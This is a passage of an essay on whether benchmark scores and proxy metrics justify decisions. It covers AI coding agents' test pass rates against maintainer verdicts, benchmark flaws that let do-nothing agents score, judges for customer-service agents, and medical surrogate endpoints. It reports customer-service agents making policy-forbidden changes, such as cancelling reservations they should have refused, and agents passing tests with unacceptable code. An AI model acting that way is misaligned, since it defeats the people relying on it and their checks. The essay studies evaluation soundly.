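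The cautious policy measured the property in question for almost every case, which makes the fall in false decisions less impressive. All its remaining errors came from the few cases it decided immediately. Dividing the averages suggests that about 4% of those immediate decisions were wrong in Tox21 and 5% in JARVIS. The Tox21 figure is worse than the 1.19% for the policy that never measured anything, so agreement among 50 known cases protected against error less than one might expect. The replays are more useful for estimating the value of a missing measurement than as evidence for the cautious policy.

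In a smaller test on 187 materials, Mansouri and Arai also compared policies for choosing one additional measurement. A policy that looked for whatever would settle the decision chose a second way of calculating the band gap. This settled 72.0% of the held-back cases, with false decisions on 0.54%. Policies that chose a measurement similar to the existing evidence settled 15.1%, with false decisions on 3.69%. The result is unsurprising, since the two band-gap calculations had a correlation of 0.98, but organisations often do the opposite and add tests like those they already run.

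Sometimes the missing evidence has already been recorded. Using only the seven assays, a simple classifier was confident enough to decide 1.55% of the held-back Tox21 compounds. When it also had a written code for each compound's chemical structure, it decided 92.0%, with false decisions on 0.95%. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the original evidence didn't include the structure.

Both replays use chemistry and materials data, so their percentages can't be applied to coding agents. The proof applies to any kind of candidate. But engineers may disagree about whether a change is fit to merge, whereas a laboratory can get a compound's p53 result by running one more assay.

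### The company's use argument

The company can now write out its own argument. Extrapolation takes two rows because the company must first infer an engineer's judgement from the tests, and then the product's later condition from that judgement.

| Inference | Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The agent's changes passed the tests on 400 of 500 tasks, or 80% | The tests ran correctly and would give the same results again |
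| Generalisation | The agent would pass about 80% of tasks like these | The tasks are a fair sample, the agent had not seen their solutions, and the company still runs the same version |
| Extrapolation to review | A change that passes the tests is fit to merge | The tests catch almost everything for which an engineer would rightly stop a change |
| Extrapolation to the product | Changes that are fit to merge keep the software working and cheap to maintain | Engineers' judgements predict later trouble |
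| Decision | The agent should merge its own passing changes if its pass rate is at least 78% | The time saved is worth more than the added harm, and the tests remain informative once merge rights depend on them |

The weakest step in the argument is from "tests pass" to "fit to merge". All 400 passing changes have the same test result, so the tests can't show which ones an engineer would reject. In METR's study of older agents, that share was roughly half of the passing changes, but the company has not measured its own.

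This gap also makes the pass rate a strange basis for the rule, since failed changes never reach the codebase. The proposed rule would approve an agent that passed 450 tasks, 50 of them with harmful changes, and reject one that passed 300 with only sound changes, even though the second would be safer to leave unreviewed.

Running another 5,000 tasks through the same tests would strengthen the generalisation step but not the weakest one. The company needs engineers' verdicts on changes that have already passed, and it is well placed to get them because its engineers still read every change. If reviews caught every bad change, reviewing the passing changes would be worthwhile as long as each review cost less than the share of passing changes that are bad multiplied by the average harm of merging a bad one. Real reviewers miss some bad changes and stop some good ones, so a review is worth somewhat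 less than that product.

The company may also be able to group the passing changes by which files they alter. Suppose its records show that engineers hardly ever stop a passing change to the documentation but often stop one to the billing code. It could then narrow its proposal, as in Freiesleben and Zezulka's last step, to letting the agent merge only documentation changes. The evidence for that rule would be the engineers' past verdicts on documentation changes, and it would hardly matter whether the agent's overall pass rate was 80% or 70%.

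## Check that the metric measures what the decision depends on

The weakest step in the company's argument was from "the tests pass" to "fit to merge". Four checks can show how far that step holds: whether the tasks cover the work, whether an agent that does nothing gets a bad score, whether the score agrees with related measures and differs from unrelated ones, and whether it matches experts' judgement of the result. It makes sense to run them in this order, which is roughly from quickest to slowest. An engineer can compare the tasks with the company's real work in a day, but expert review of 500 changes may take weeks.

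### Whether the tasks cover the work

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how researchers choose benchmark tasks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new language model benchmarks and kept 445. Twenty-nine experts then answered the same questions about these papers, such as where the tasks came from and what evidence supported the claims.

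Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones, such as questions about a fictional conversation. In 27%, at least some tasks came from a convenience sample, meaning data that was easy to get. Only 17.1% drew any tasks at random from a defined range. Convenience sampling can subtly distort a score. AIME is a mathematics competition that students take without calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on AIME questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

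Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted as evidence even a suggestion that the design captured what users want. These percentages are approximate, because when a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, the two reviewers' answers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

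Benchmarks can also miss a relevant capability entirely. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 public benchmark questions by the model capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up. None of it concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously. Good scores on all of these benchmarks therefore wouldn't show whether a model has those capabilities, and developers have to test for them separately.

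The hypothetical company can compare its 500 tasks with the changes its engineers merged last year, by size, purpose and part of the codebase. Size alone can matter a lot. In METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified, the original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, while the changes in an earlier METR study averaged more than 500 lines. If the company's tasks are mostly small fixes but the agent will also merge whole features, the pass rate won't show how well the agent handles those features.

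### An agent that does nothing

A null agent takes no action or returns an empty answer. It has no ability for the test to measure, so any points it earns come from the test's design.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that serves a simulated customer and can change records in a database. It scores the agent by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state. Some of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these requests, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that returns only empty responses also leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model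 at the time, passed 35%.

This makes other agents' scores hard to interpret. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives results for 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, or 27 tasks. If doing nothing passes 38% of these tasks, or 19, the other 31 require action. Claude could have passed all 19 and only 8 of the 31, or none of the 19 and 27 of the 31, so its success rate on tasks that require action could be anywhere from 26% to 87%.

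GPT-5, at a medium reasoning setting, scored 30%, below the null agent's score. It may still have been more useful if it completed bookings, which a null agent cannot do. But 30% is 15 tasks, so GPT-5 must have failed at least 4 of the 19 that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions that a sound agent benchmark must meet. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question. The airline tasks lack it. Outcome validity means that a passing result shows that the agent succeeded, which fails on SWE-bench Verified when an incorrect patch passes incomplete tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

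Beating a null agent is a low bar, however. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) run a null-agent check before they let anyone optimise a system against a metric. In one application, which converts code from one database system to another, they found that converted code can install cleanly and still be wrong. When they checked 216 converted units against a real database, they could show that only 108 were correct.

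The company can run the tests for its 500 tasks on unchanged code. In SWE-bench, an empty change should always fail, because each task includes tests that failed before the original fix. The company's tasks may lack such tests. If a task's tests only check that existing features still work, an agent can pass by changing nothing, and the company should either add a test that fails on the unchanged code or drop the task.

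### Related and unrelated measures

Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety test agreed with related measures and hardly at all with unrelated ones. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in 56 benchmarks, 17 meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning and 39 meant to measure aspects of safety. They ran 53 models on the benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what each was meant to measure. They then calculated how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed on the order of the models, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. They left out eight benchmarks, four because they hardly separated the models and four because of problems with the answer format.

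Scores on benchmarks for the same capability were generally correlated, but they often correlated just as well with scores on benchmarks for other capabilities. A model that ranks first in "reasoning" may therefore just be strong in general. Benchmarks for the same safety concept were often weakly correlated, and for some pairs the correlation was close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, since safety may have several parts that vary independently. But a buyer who uses one benchmark to choose the safer of two models might have chosen the other model using a different benchmark.

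The method does distinguish between benchmarks that should differ. Some measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others measure whether it avoids refusing harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, which is the trade-off the second kind was designed to reveal.

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is the clearest example of a misleading label. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" might be biased, or it might just reason badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The average difference in correlation was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is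 often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. A company that released a model because this score had improved might have released one that reasons better but is just as biased.

Two benchmarks can also agree because they score answers in the same way. In one comparison, a shared format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by a model, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Similarly, if the engineers who wrote the invented company's tests write a second set in the same style, the two sets will probably agree, but they may have the same gaps. Warnings from a separate code-analysis tool would be a more independent comparison. The company should also check whether the pass rate depends on something that ought not to matter much, such as the wording of the task description. If the agent passes mainly when the description names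 the file to edit, the pass rate partly measures how well people write descriptions.

### When two tests of validity disagree

Evaluators can use correlations among benchmarks in two ways, which may give conflicting answers. Louis Zhu showed this in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) while examining whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools, measure anything beyond general ability. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026, where 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) had scores on all four and on eight other benchmarks.

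The structural test uses factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could explain why scores rise and fall together. If the economic benchmarks measured a distinct capability, they should form a factor of their own. Zhu kept a factor only if it accounted for more variation than 95% of the corresponding factors in random data of the same size. The first factor had a value of 9.53, well above its threshold of 1.79, but the second had 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only one factor remained, so the economic benchmarks failed the structural test.

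The predictive test hides one benchmark at a time and predicts its scores from the other eleven. Zhu compared predictions from a single average of the eleven with predictions from three factors:

gain = (mean squared error using the average) − (mean squared error using three factors)

A positive gain means that the average leaves out useful information. The economic benchmarks passed this predictive test, with a gain of 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) with all scores on a common scale. The average explained about 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors about 81%.

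Both results can be correct because the tests measure different things. A factor has to stand out from random noise, which is difficult with only 96 configurations, but a consistent pattern too faint to count as a factor can still improve predictions.

The predictive result is weaker than it sounds, though. The three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks too, not just the economic ones. The gain also reversed when Louis Zhu used tree-based prediction methods, although those methods were less accurate overall. Zhu recommends running both tests and stating which one a benchmark passed. The average may be enough for a buyer who only wants a generally strong model, but the predictive test is more relevant to a buyer deciding whether one more benchmark is worth running. Neither test shows whether the models would do well at paid work, because Zhu used only scores from the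 leaderboard.

### Expert judgement of the outcome

An evaluator can get closer to the target outcome by asking experts to judge the system's output. Im (2026) did this in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* for customer service agents on tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench. He ran 2,160 conversations based on 90 airline and retail tasks and scored them in several ways. The benchmark's native scoring compares the final database with the correct one. A model judge reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded. A third method, based on committed actions, checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

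Companies often use model judges for live services, where nobody has written down the correct final database. Im found that native scoring and the judge agreed on only 56.2% of conversations, even though the judge nearly always gave the same verdict when it judged a conversation again. The judge passed 92.3% of the conversations that native scoring failed.

Im and a colleague then labelled 120 conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation it should have refused to cancel.

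| Scoring method | Agreement with the human labels on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Forbidden changes it passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations it failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge (GPT-4.1 mini) | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| Stronger judge (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| Stronger judge with the policy document | 58% | 0 | 40 |
| Check on committed actions | 77% | 0 | 2 |
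| Native scoring | 82% | 0 | 9 |

The small judge seems to have been misled by polite conversations that ended smoothly. With the policy document, the stronger judge caught every forbidden change, but it also marked as failures most of the conversations in which the agent had made no mistakes. Newer judges may do better, and a company should test its own judge before relying on it.

The check on committed actions did well with very little information, but it caught only 24 of the 53 conversations in which human labelers marked the agent's decision about changing data as wrong. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change, but the agent got the content or timing wrong. An agent that does nothing would pass this check on every task that calls for no change. The check therefore suits a company that mainly wants to stop forbidden actions, but it cannot show that customers got what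 they needed.

Human labels have limits too. The two annotators agreed only modestly on whether the agent had complied with policy, and no automatic method did better than labelling every conversation compliant. Im was one annotator and the other worked at the same organisation, so a more independent panel might have reached different verdicts.

For code, the relevant experts are the people who maintain it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its average pass rate on the human-written tests was 38%. METR's staff read 15 of its changes, four of which had passed the tests, and judged none ready to merge.

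The faults METR's staff found suggest that the tests measured whether the code worked, but not whether it was well documented or formatted, or had adequate tests of its own. All 11 changes that failed the tests had faults in their core functionality, compared with one of the four that passed. But all four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems, and these faults were about as common among the changes that failed. Four changes are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense, because running code shows whether it works and not whether anyone has documented it. The staff estimated that a passing change would take 26 minutes to fix, on average, while the tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours.

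In METR's larger 2026 study, which used five models and 95 tasks, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. To check whether maintainers were rejecting good work over small details, METR also counted a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, which about 85% of the human-written changes achieved. The agents' success rates were still only about half as high as their test scores. Later models showed signs of improvement. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 mostly turned failed tests into passing changes with poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved the quality. Agents released since then may have narrowed the gap further.

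### When a ranking is enough

Moritz Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which introduces his book of the same name, argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is their rankings, because accuracy figures rarely carry over from one dataset to another.

His evidence goes beyond the rebuilt ImageNet. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, even though CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures from only ten classes. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could apart from its size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

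Hardt doesn't think this stability extends automatically to language models. The image models in these comparisons had trained on the same data, but language models have trained on different and mostly unknown data, some of which may resemble the test. He compares this to a weaker student beating a stronger one by cramming. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports that even benchmarks for similar skills give contradictory rankings of language models. It proposes giving every model the same practice on each benchmark's kind of task before testing it, which brings the rankings closer together. These rankings compare what the models could do after that practice, so a buyer who plans to use a model as it comes may care more about the ranking without it.

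Combining tasks by averaging ranks causes a different problem, because the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, while B still averages 1.67. B now leads, although neither A's nor B's performance has changed.

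A stable ranking can support decisions that only compare options, such as a developer's choice between two training methods or a buyer's choice of which agents to try first. It can't show whether an agent meets a threshold such as 78%, because the best agent available may still not be good enough. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, adds that the two uses put different people at risk. A developer who follows a misleading ranking usually wastes some of its own time and money, but when someone wrongly certifies a system as ready, the harm often falls on users who had no part in the decision.

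A company should also check that the ranking is based on the quality that matters for its decision. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers reviewed 61 passing changes from GPT-5 and 60 from Claude Opus 4, so the two models were almost level on the tests. But the maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes showed that GPT-5 was substantially weaker at code quality. A company that planned to merge changes without reading them would want to know this before choosing between the models.

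### The company's 500 judged changes

The invented company now asks its maintainers to judge all 500 changes, including the 100 that failed the tests. It doesn't tell them which changes passed, because knowing this could influence their verdicts.

| | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Failed the tests | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 245 | 255 | 500 |

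A change that passes the tests has a 60% chance of being acceptable (240 of 400), and one that fails has a 5% chance (5 of 100). Without a test result, the chance is 49% (245 of 500). A failure is therefore strong evidence against a change, but a pass is only weak evidence for it, because the tests pass 63% of the unacceptable changes as well as 98% of the acceptable ones.

The tests do measure something relevant. If the company treats a pass as "acceptable" and a failure as "not acceptable", it agrees with the maintainers on 335 changes, or 67%. Rejecting everything would agree with them on 255, or 51%. But failed changes never reach the codebase, and the company would have merged 160 changes under the proposed rule that its maintainers would have rejected.

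How bad a 60% acceptance rate is depends partly on how strict the maintainers are. Those in METR's study accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already merged. If the company's maintainers were equally strict with their colleagues, the agent's rate would be about 88% of the human rate (0.60 ÷ 0.68). The company can measure its own human rate by mixing some unlabelled human-written changes into the review.

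The company should also ask the maintainers why they rejected each change. If most of the 160 rejected changes have awkward variable names, an automatic formatter or a better prompt might solve the problem. If even a few would charge customers the wrong amount, the company has a good reason to keep reading the changes that pass. In either case, it can safely send failed changes straight back to the agent, because an engineer who read all 100 would find only five worth merging.

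## Check that acting on the proxy improves the outcome

An agent with a higher pass rate may not write better software, even though the company's maintainers accepted far more of the changes that passed the tests than of those that failed. Suppose the vendor updates the agent, which now passes 420 tasks instead of 400. If the 20 extra passes were like the earlier ones, 60% of them, or about 12, would be acceptable. But if the update only made the agent better at handling the exact cases that the tests check, the maintainers might reject all 20.

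The maintainers' verdicts show what to expect of a change that has passed, but not how efforts to raise the pass rate affect the software. Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because doctors often judge a treatment by its effect on a measurement such as blood pressure, while patients want to live longer or feel better. In a clinical trial, the proxy is called a surrogate endpoint and the target outcome is called the true endpoint.

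### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress these extra beats, so the drugs seemed likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first looked for one of three drugs that suppressed the patient's extra beats on a heart monitor. They found one for 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). These patients were then randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already responded to treatment, as judged by the proxy.

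After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), the final analysis, reported 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted only those would have missed the harm. The researchers could not explain why the drugs increased deaths.

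### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition in the same year. A response counts as a surrogate if a valid test of whether the treatments affect it is also a valid test of whether they affect the true endpoint. He turned this into two criteria, which he wrote in terms of event rates over time. For a single yes-or-no outcome *T*, a surrogate *S* and a treatment *Z*, they amount to

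P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*)

The upper line means that once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the patient's risk. The lower line means that the surrogate result does tell us something about the risk. To see why the upper line matters, we can write the risk under a given treatment as a sum over the possible surrogate results:

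P(*T* | *Z*) = Σ P(*T* | *S* = *s*, *Z*) × P(*S* = *s* | *Z*) = Σ P(*T* | *S* = *s*) × P(*S* = *s* | *Z*)

The treatment appears on the right only in the chance of each surrogate result, so a treatment that does not change the surrogate cannot change the outcome. Inferring a changed outcome from a changed surrogate also requires the lower line, and requires that the changes in risk do not cancel out exactly.

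The heart drugs do not fit the upper line. If they had affected survival only by suppressing extra beats, and fewer extra beats meant a lower risk, patients on the drugs would have died less often than patients not taking them.

Prentice stressed that a surrogate works only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Even for one kind of treatment, a suitable surrogate can be hard to define. Prentice considered using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer in place of deaths to evaluate screening programmes. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that the cancers it left out were hardly ever fatal, but narrow enough that women diagnosed with advanced cancer had the same risk of dying whether or not they had been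 screened.

The criteria are also hard to check. Even a randomised trial doesn't rule out hidden common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, because patients' surrogate results come after the random assignment (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*).

They use the arrhythmia drugs to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse. This can happen if the treatment also does harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Hidden common causes can also contribute. If damaged heart muscle caused both the extra beats and the deaths, for example, suppressing the beats would not repair the muscle. The paradox can also arise because patients differ. A drug might lower blood pressure in many people whose pressure was harmless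 and raise it in a few whose pressure was already dangerous, so that average blood pressure fell but more people died.

### Correlation across patients and across trials

A more practical approach is to compare many trials and check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the true endpoint. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, call this trial-level surrogacy and distinguish it from patient-level surrogacy, which only means that patients with better surrogate results tend to have better outcomes.

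Some breast cancer patients have drug treatment before surgery, and in some of them it leaves no detectable invasive tumour. These patients later had recurrences and other serious events at less than half the rate of the rest (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the treatments' effects on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on these later events (95% interval 0% to 25%). A doctor could reasonably use tumour disappearance to tell a patient about her prospects, but a regulator could hardly use it to choose between two drugs.

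Critics replied that the 12 trials compared very different treatments and mixed several types of breast cancer, so the 3% may be too pessimistic. Some wanted to accept the surrogate on the patient-level evidence alone. Buyse and colleagues answer that a correlation between patients isn't evidence about treatment effects, even when the available evidence about those effects is weak. Their answer seems right.

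Other surrogates do much better. In HER2-positive breast cancer, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies is a good surrogate for survival. In an analysis that excluded one outlying trial, treatments' effects on this surrogate explained 85% (67% to 100%) of the variation in their effects on survival. It took about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die but about 13 years for 20% to die, so using the surrogate could halve the wait for a result.

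A surrogate can also stop being a reliable guide to the outcome. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatments' effects on the time until the disease got worse once explained 98% of the variation in their effects on survival, but 46% in a later, larger analysis. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments for patients whose cancer had progressed may have weakened the link. The link can also weaken when doctors respond to the surrogate itself by giving stronger treatment to patients whose tumours have not disappeared. If engineers likewise spend more time repairing the work of an agent that often fails tests, the company may end up with equally good software from two agents with very different pass rates.

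The maintainers' verdicts compare individual changes, so they are equivalent to patient-level evidence. Trial-level evidence would compare versions of the agent to see whether those with higher pass rates also produced more acceptable changes. METR's comparison of two Claude models is one discouraging data point, because the newer model mostly turned test failures into passing changes of poor quality.

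### What regulators let a surrogate decide

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more on a surrogate endpoint as the evidence for it improves. FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* describes three levels. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation and cannot support approval. A surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval of a drug for a serious disease, but the maker must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. A validated surrogate, backed by a clear mechanism and strong clinical data, can support traditional approval.

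The FDA also accepts each surrogate only for specific uses. Its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists each one with the disease, patient group, type of approval and drug mechanism it applies to. For example, a reduction in amyloid plaques in the brain can support only accelerated approval, and only for antibody drugs in early Alzheimer's disease. Blood pressure can support ordinary approval of drugs for hypertension, however they work. If confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit, the FDA stops accepting the surrogate for that use.

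The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that Zepzelca lost its accelerated approval for this use on September 30, 2026, after a confirmatory trial did not show that patients lived longer on it. The drug is still approved as a maintenance treatment in combination with another drug.

Fully validating a surrogate takes a lot of evidence. In December, the FDA (2025) accepted hip bone density as a validated surrogate in trials of osteoporosis drugs for post-menopausal women at risk of fractures. According to UCSF, whose researchers worked on the project, the team collected data from 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients. The whole effort took 12 years, according to *Proxy Praxis*, published by the innovation policy think tank IFP. Delays like this harm patients, who wait longer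 for drugs that work. Accelerated approval is a compromise that lets regulators approve a drug for now based on a plausible surrogate, as long as someone measures the real outcome later.

### Judging a proxy by the decisions it leads to

Technology companies can run far more trials than drug makers. In an A/B test, a company shows randomly chosen users a new version of a product and compares them with users who see the current one. Netflix runs thousands of these tests a year. It might care about whether subscribers stay, but most product changes affect this too little for an ordinary test to detect. Companies therefore often base their decisions on a more sensitive proxy, such as how much people use the service.

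In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) propose judging such a proxy by the results of using it. They take a set of past tests, work out which version a decision rule would have launched in each, and add up the effects of those launches on the true goal to get the rule's cumulative returns. The method can compare any rules, including two that use the same metric with different thresholds.

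Adding up the measured gains of launched changes tends to overstate their total effect, because of the winner's curse. Changes that win a test tend to have been lucky as well as good, so their measured effects exaggerate their true ones. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that do nothing, and random noise gives the measured effects a standard deviation of one point. If the company launches every change with a positive result, it will launch about 50, with an average measured gain of 0.8 points. Those gains will add up to about 40 points, although the true gain is zero. With 1,000 such tests, the error would grow to about 400 points.

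The same thing happens when the company picks winners by a proxy. By chance, the group that sees the new version may contain more heavy users, who click more and stay subscribed longer. The new version then appears to improve clicks and retention even though it affected neither. Chou, Gray and colleagues give clickbait as the classic example. People who click a lot may be loyal subscribers, but tricking people into clicking doesn't make them loyal.

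Their remedy is cross-validation, which separates the data that pick the winner from the data that measure its effect:

1. Randomly divide the users in each past test into groups, for example ten.
2. Set one group aside and apply the decision rule to the other nine.
3. Measure how the chosen version did on the true goal in the group set aside.
4. Repeat this for every group, then average the results over all groups and tests.

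A chance imbalance among the nine groups can still lead to the wrong choice, but it no longer inflates the measured gain. The estimate will usually be slightly too low because the rule uses only nine tenths of the data. Using more groups reduces this error. In simulations with few users per test, the obvious method selected a proxy whose true effects were almost unrelated to the goal, while cross-validation selected the better proxy at every sample size.

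Chou, Gray and colleagues then applied cross-validation to 123 past Netflix tests of changes meant to increase engagement. They compared the existing rule, which launched the version with the largest statistically significant gain on an old proxy, with two alternatives. The first used a new proxy instead. The second launched the version with the largest gain on the new proxy if its gain on either proxy was significant. They estimated that the second alternative would have increased the cumulative gains on the true goal by about 33%, and Netflix adopted it. Without cross-validation, it would have looked far better than the first alternative, but with cross-validation the two were about equal.

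The evidence for the 33% is suggestive. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the team tried several other rules on the same tests, so a little of the winning rule's advantage may have been luck. But switching was easy and the likely gain was large. Netflix had good reason to switch without being sure, as long as the new rule was unlikely to be much worse than the old one.

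### Why the better guide depends on the size of the test

Sometimes a company can measure the true goal in the same test as the proxy, but less precisely, and has to decide which to follow. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) works out the answer by assuming that true effects across tests follow a bell curve centred on zero.

Take the rule "launch if the measured effect is positive". For a metric with measured effect *m*, the expected true effect on the goal is *m* multiplied by (covariance ÷ variance of *m*), where the covariance is between the metric's true effects and the goal's. Counting only the launches, *m* contributes on average 0.4 times its standard deviation per test. Multiplying the two gives

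return per test ≈ 0.4 × (covariance of true effects) ÷ (standard deviation of *m*)

The factor of 0.4 is the same for every metric, so we can leave it out when comparing them. In Chou's simulations, the proxy's true effects have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.08 with the goal's. The goal's true effects have a variance of 0.01, which is also their covariance with themselves. With *n* users in each arm (the group that sees one version), noise adds a variance of 50/*n* to the proxy and 32/*n* to the goal. At 1,000 users per arm, the scores are

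proxy: 0.08 ÷ √(1 + 0.05) = 0.078

true goal: 0.01 ÷ √(0.01 + 0.032) = 0.049

The company would do better to follow the proxy, even though it can see the goal itself. At 10,000 users the order reverses:

| Users per arm | Proxy alone | True goal alone | Best blend | Weight on the proxy in the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.078 | 0.049 | 0.079 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 0.080 | 0.087 | 0.091 | 6% |

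In the small test, noise accounts for about 76% of the variation in the goal's measured effects, compared with 5% for the proxy. In the larger test, noise accounts for only 24% of the variation in the goal. The proxy hardly improves because it had little noise to begin with, and adding users doesn't fix its imperfect match with the goal. Its score cannot exceed 0.08, while the goal's can approach 0.1. The two scores are equal at about 5,550 users per arm.

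Chou proposes a weighted average of the two measured effects, with weights that depend on the size of the test, instead of switching at that point. In the small test, the proxy's effects are about five times as large as the goal's, so a 46% weight still gives the proxy most of the influence. Averaging adds almost nothing in that test, but at 10,000 users it returns about 4% more than the goal alone and 14% more than the proxy alone.

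These results also depend on the decision rule. If the company launches only changes with gains that are statistically significant at a one-sided 5% level, the proxy still does better than the goal at 10,000 users (0.079 against 0.063 on the same scale), because the goal is noisier and seldom reaches significance.

More data can make a misleading proxy more dangerous. Chou simulated changes that had no effect on the goal. When he decided by the proxy alone, he approved more of these changes with larger tests, because larger tests were better at detecting real effects on the proxy. Blending the proxy with the goal reduced this problem as he gave the goal more weight.

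Chou estimated the weights for a Netflix programme from 15 tests. Clicks, the proxy, were about six times as sensitive as plays, the goal. The best blend gave clicks 52% of the weight at the typical size of 5 million users per arm and about 10% at 25 million. According to the model, the blend beat both metrics at every size, and clicks alone beat plays alone even in the largest tests. These are estimates from past tests under the bell-curve assumption, and Chou doesn't report how later launches turned out.

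### What the same test would require for AI benchmarks

To judge a benchmark this way, an AI developer would need the benchmark scores of the old and new models for many past releases. It would also need an estimate of how each release changed the target outcome, ideally from randomly assigning users to the old or new model. It could then add up the effects of the releases that a rule such as "release if the score rises" would have approved.

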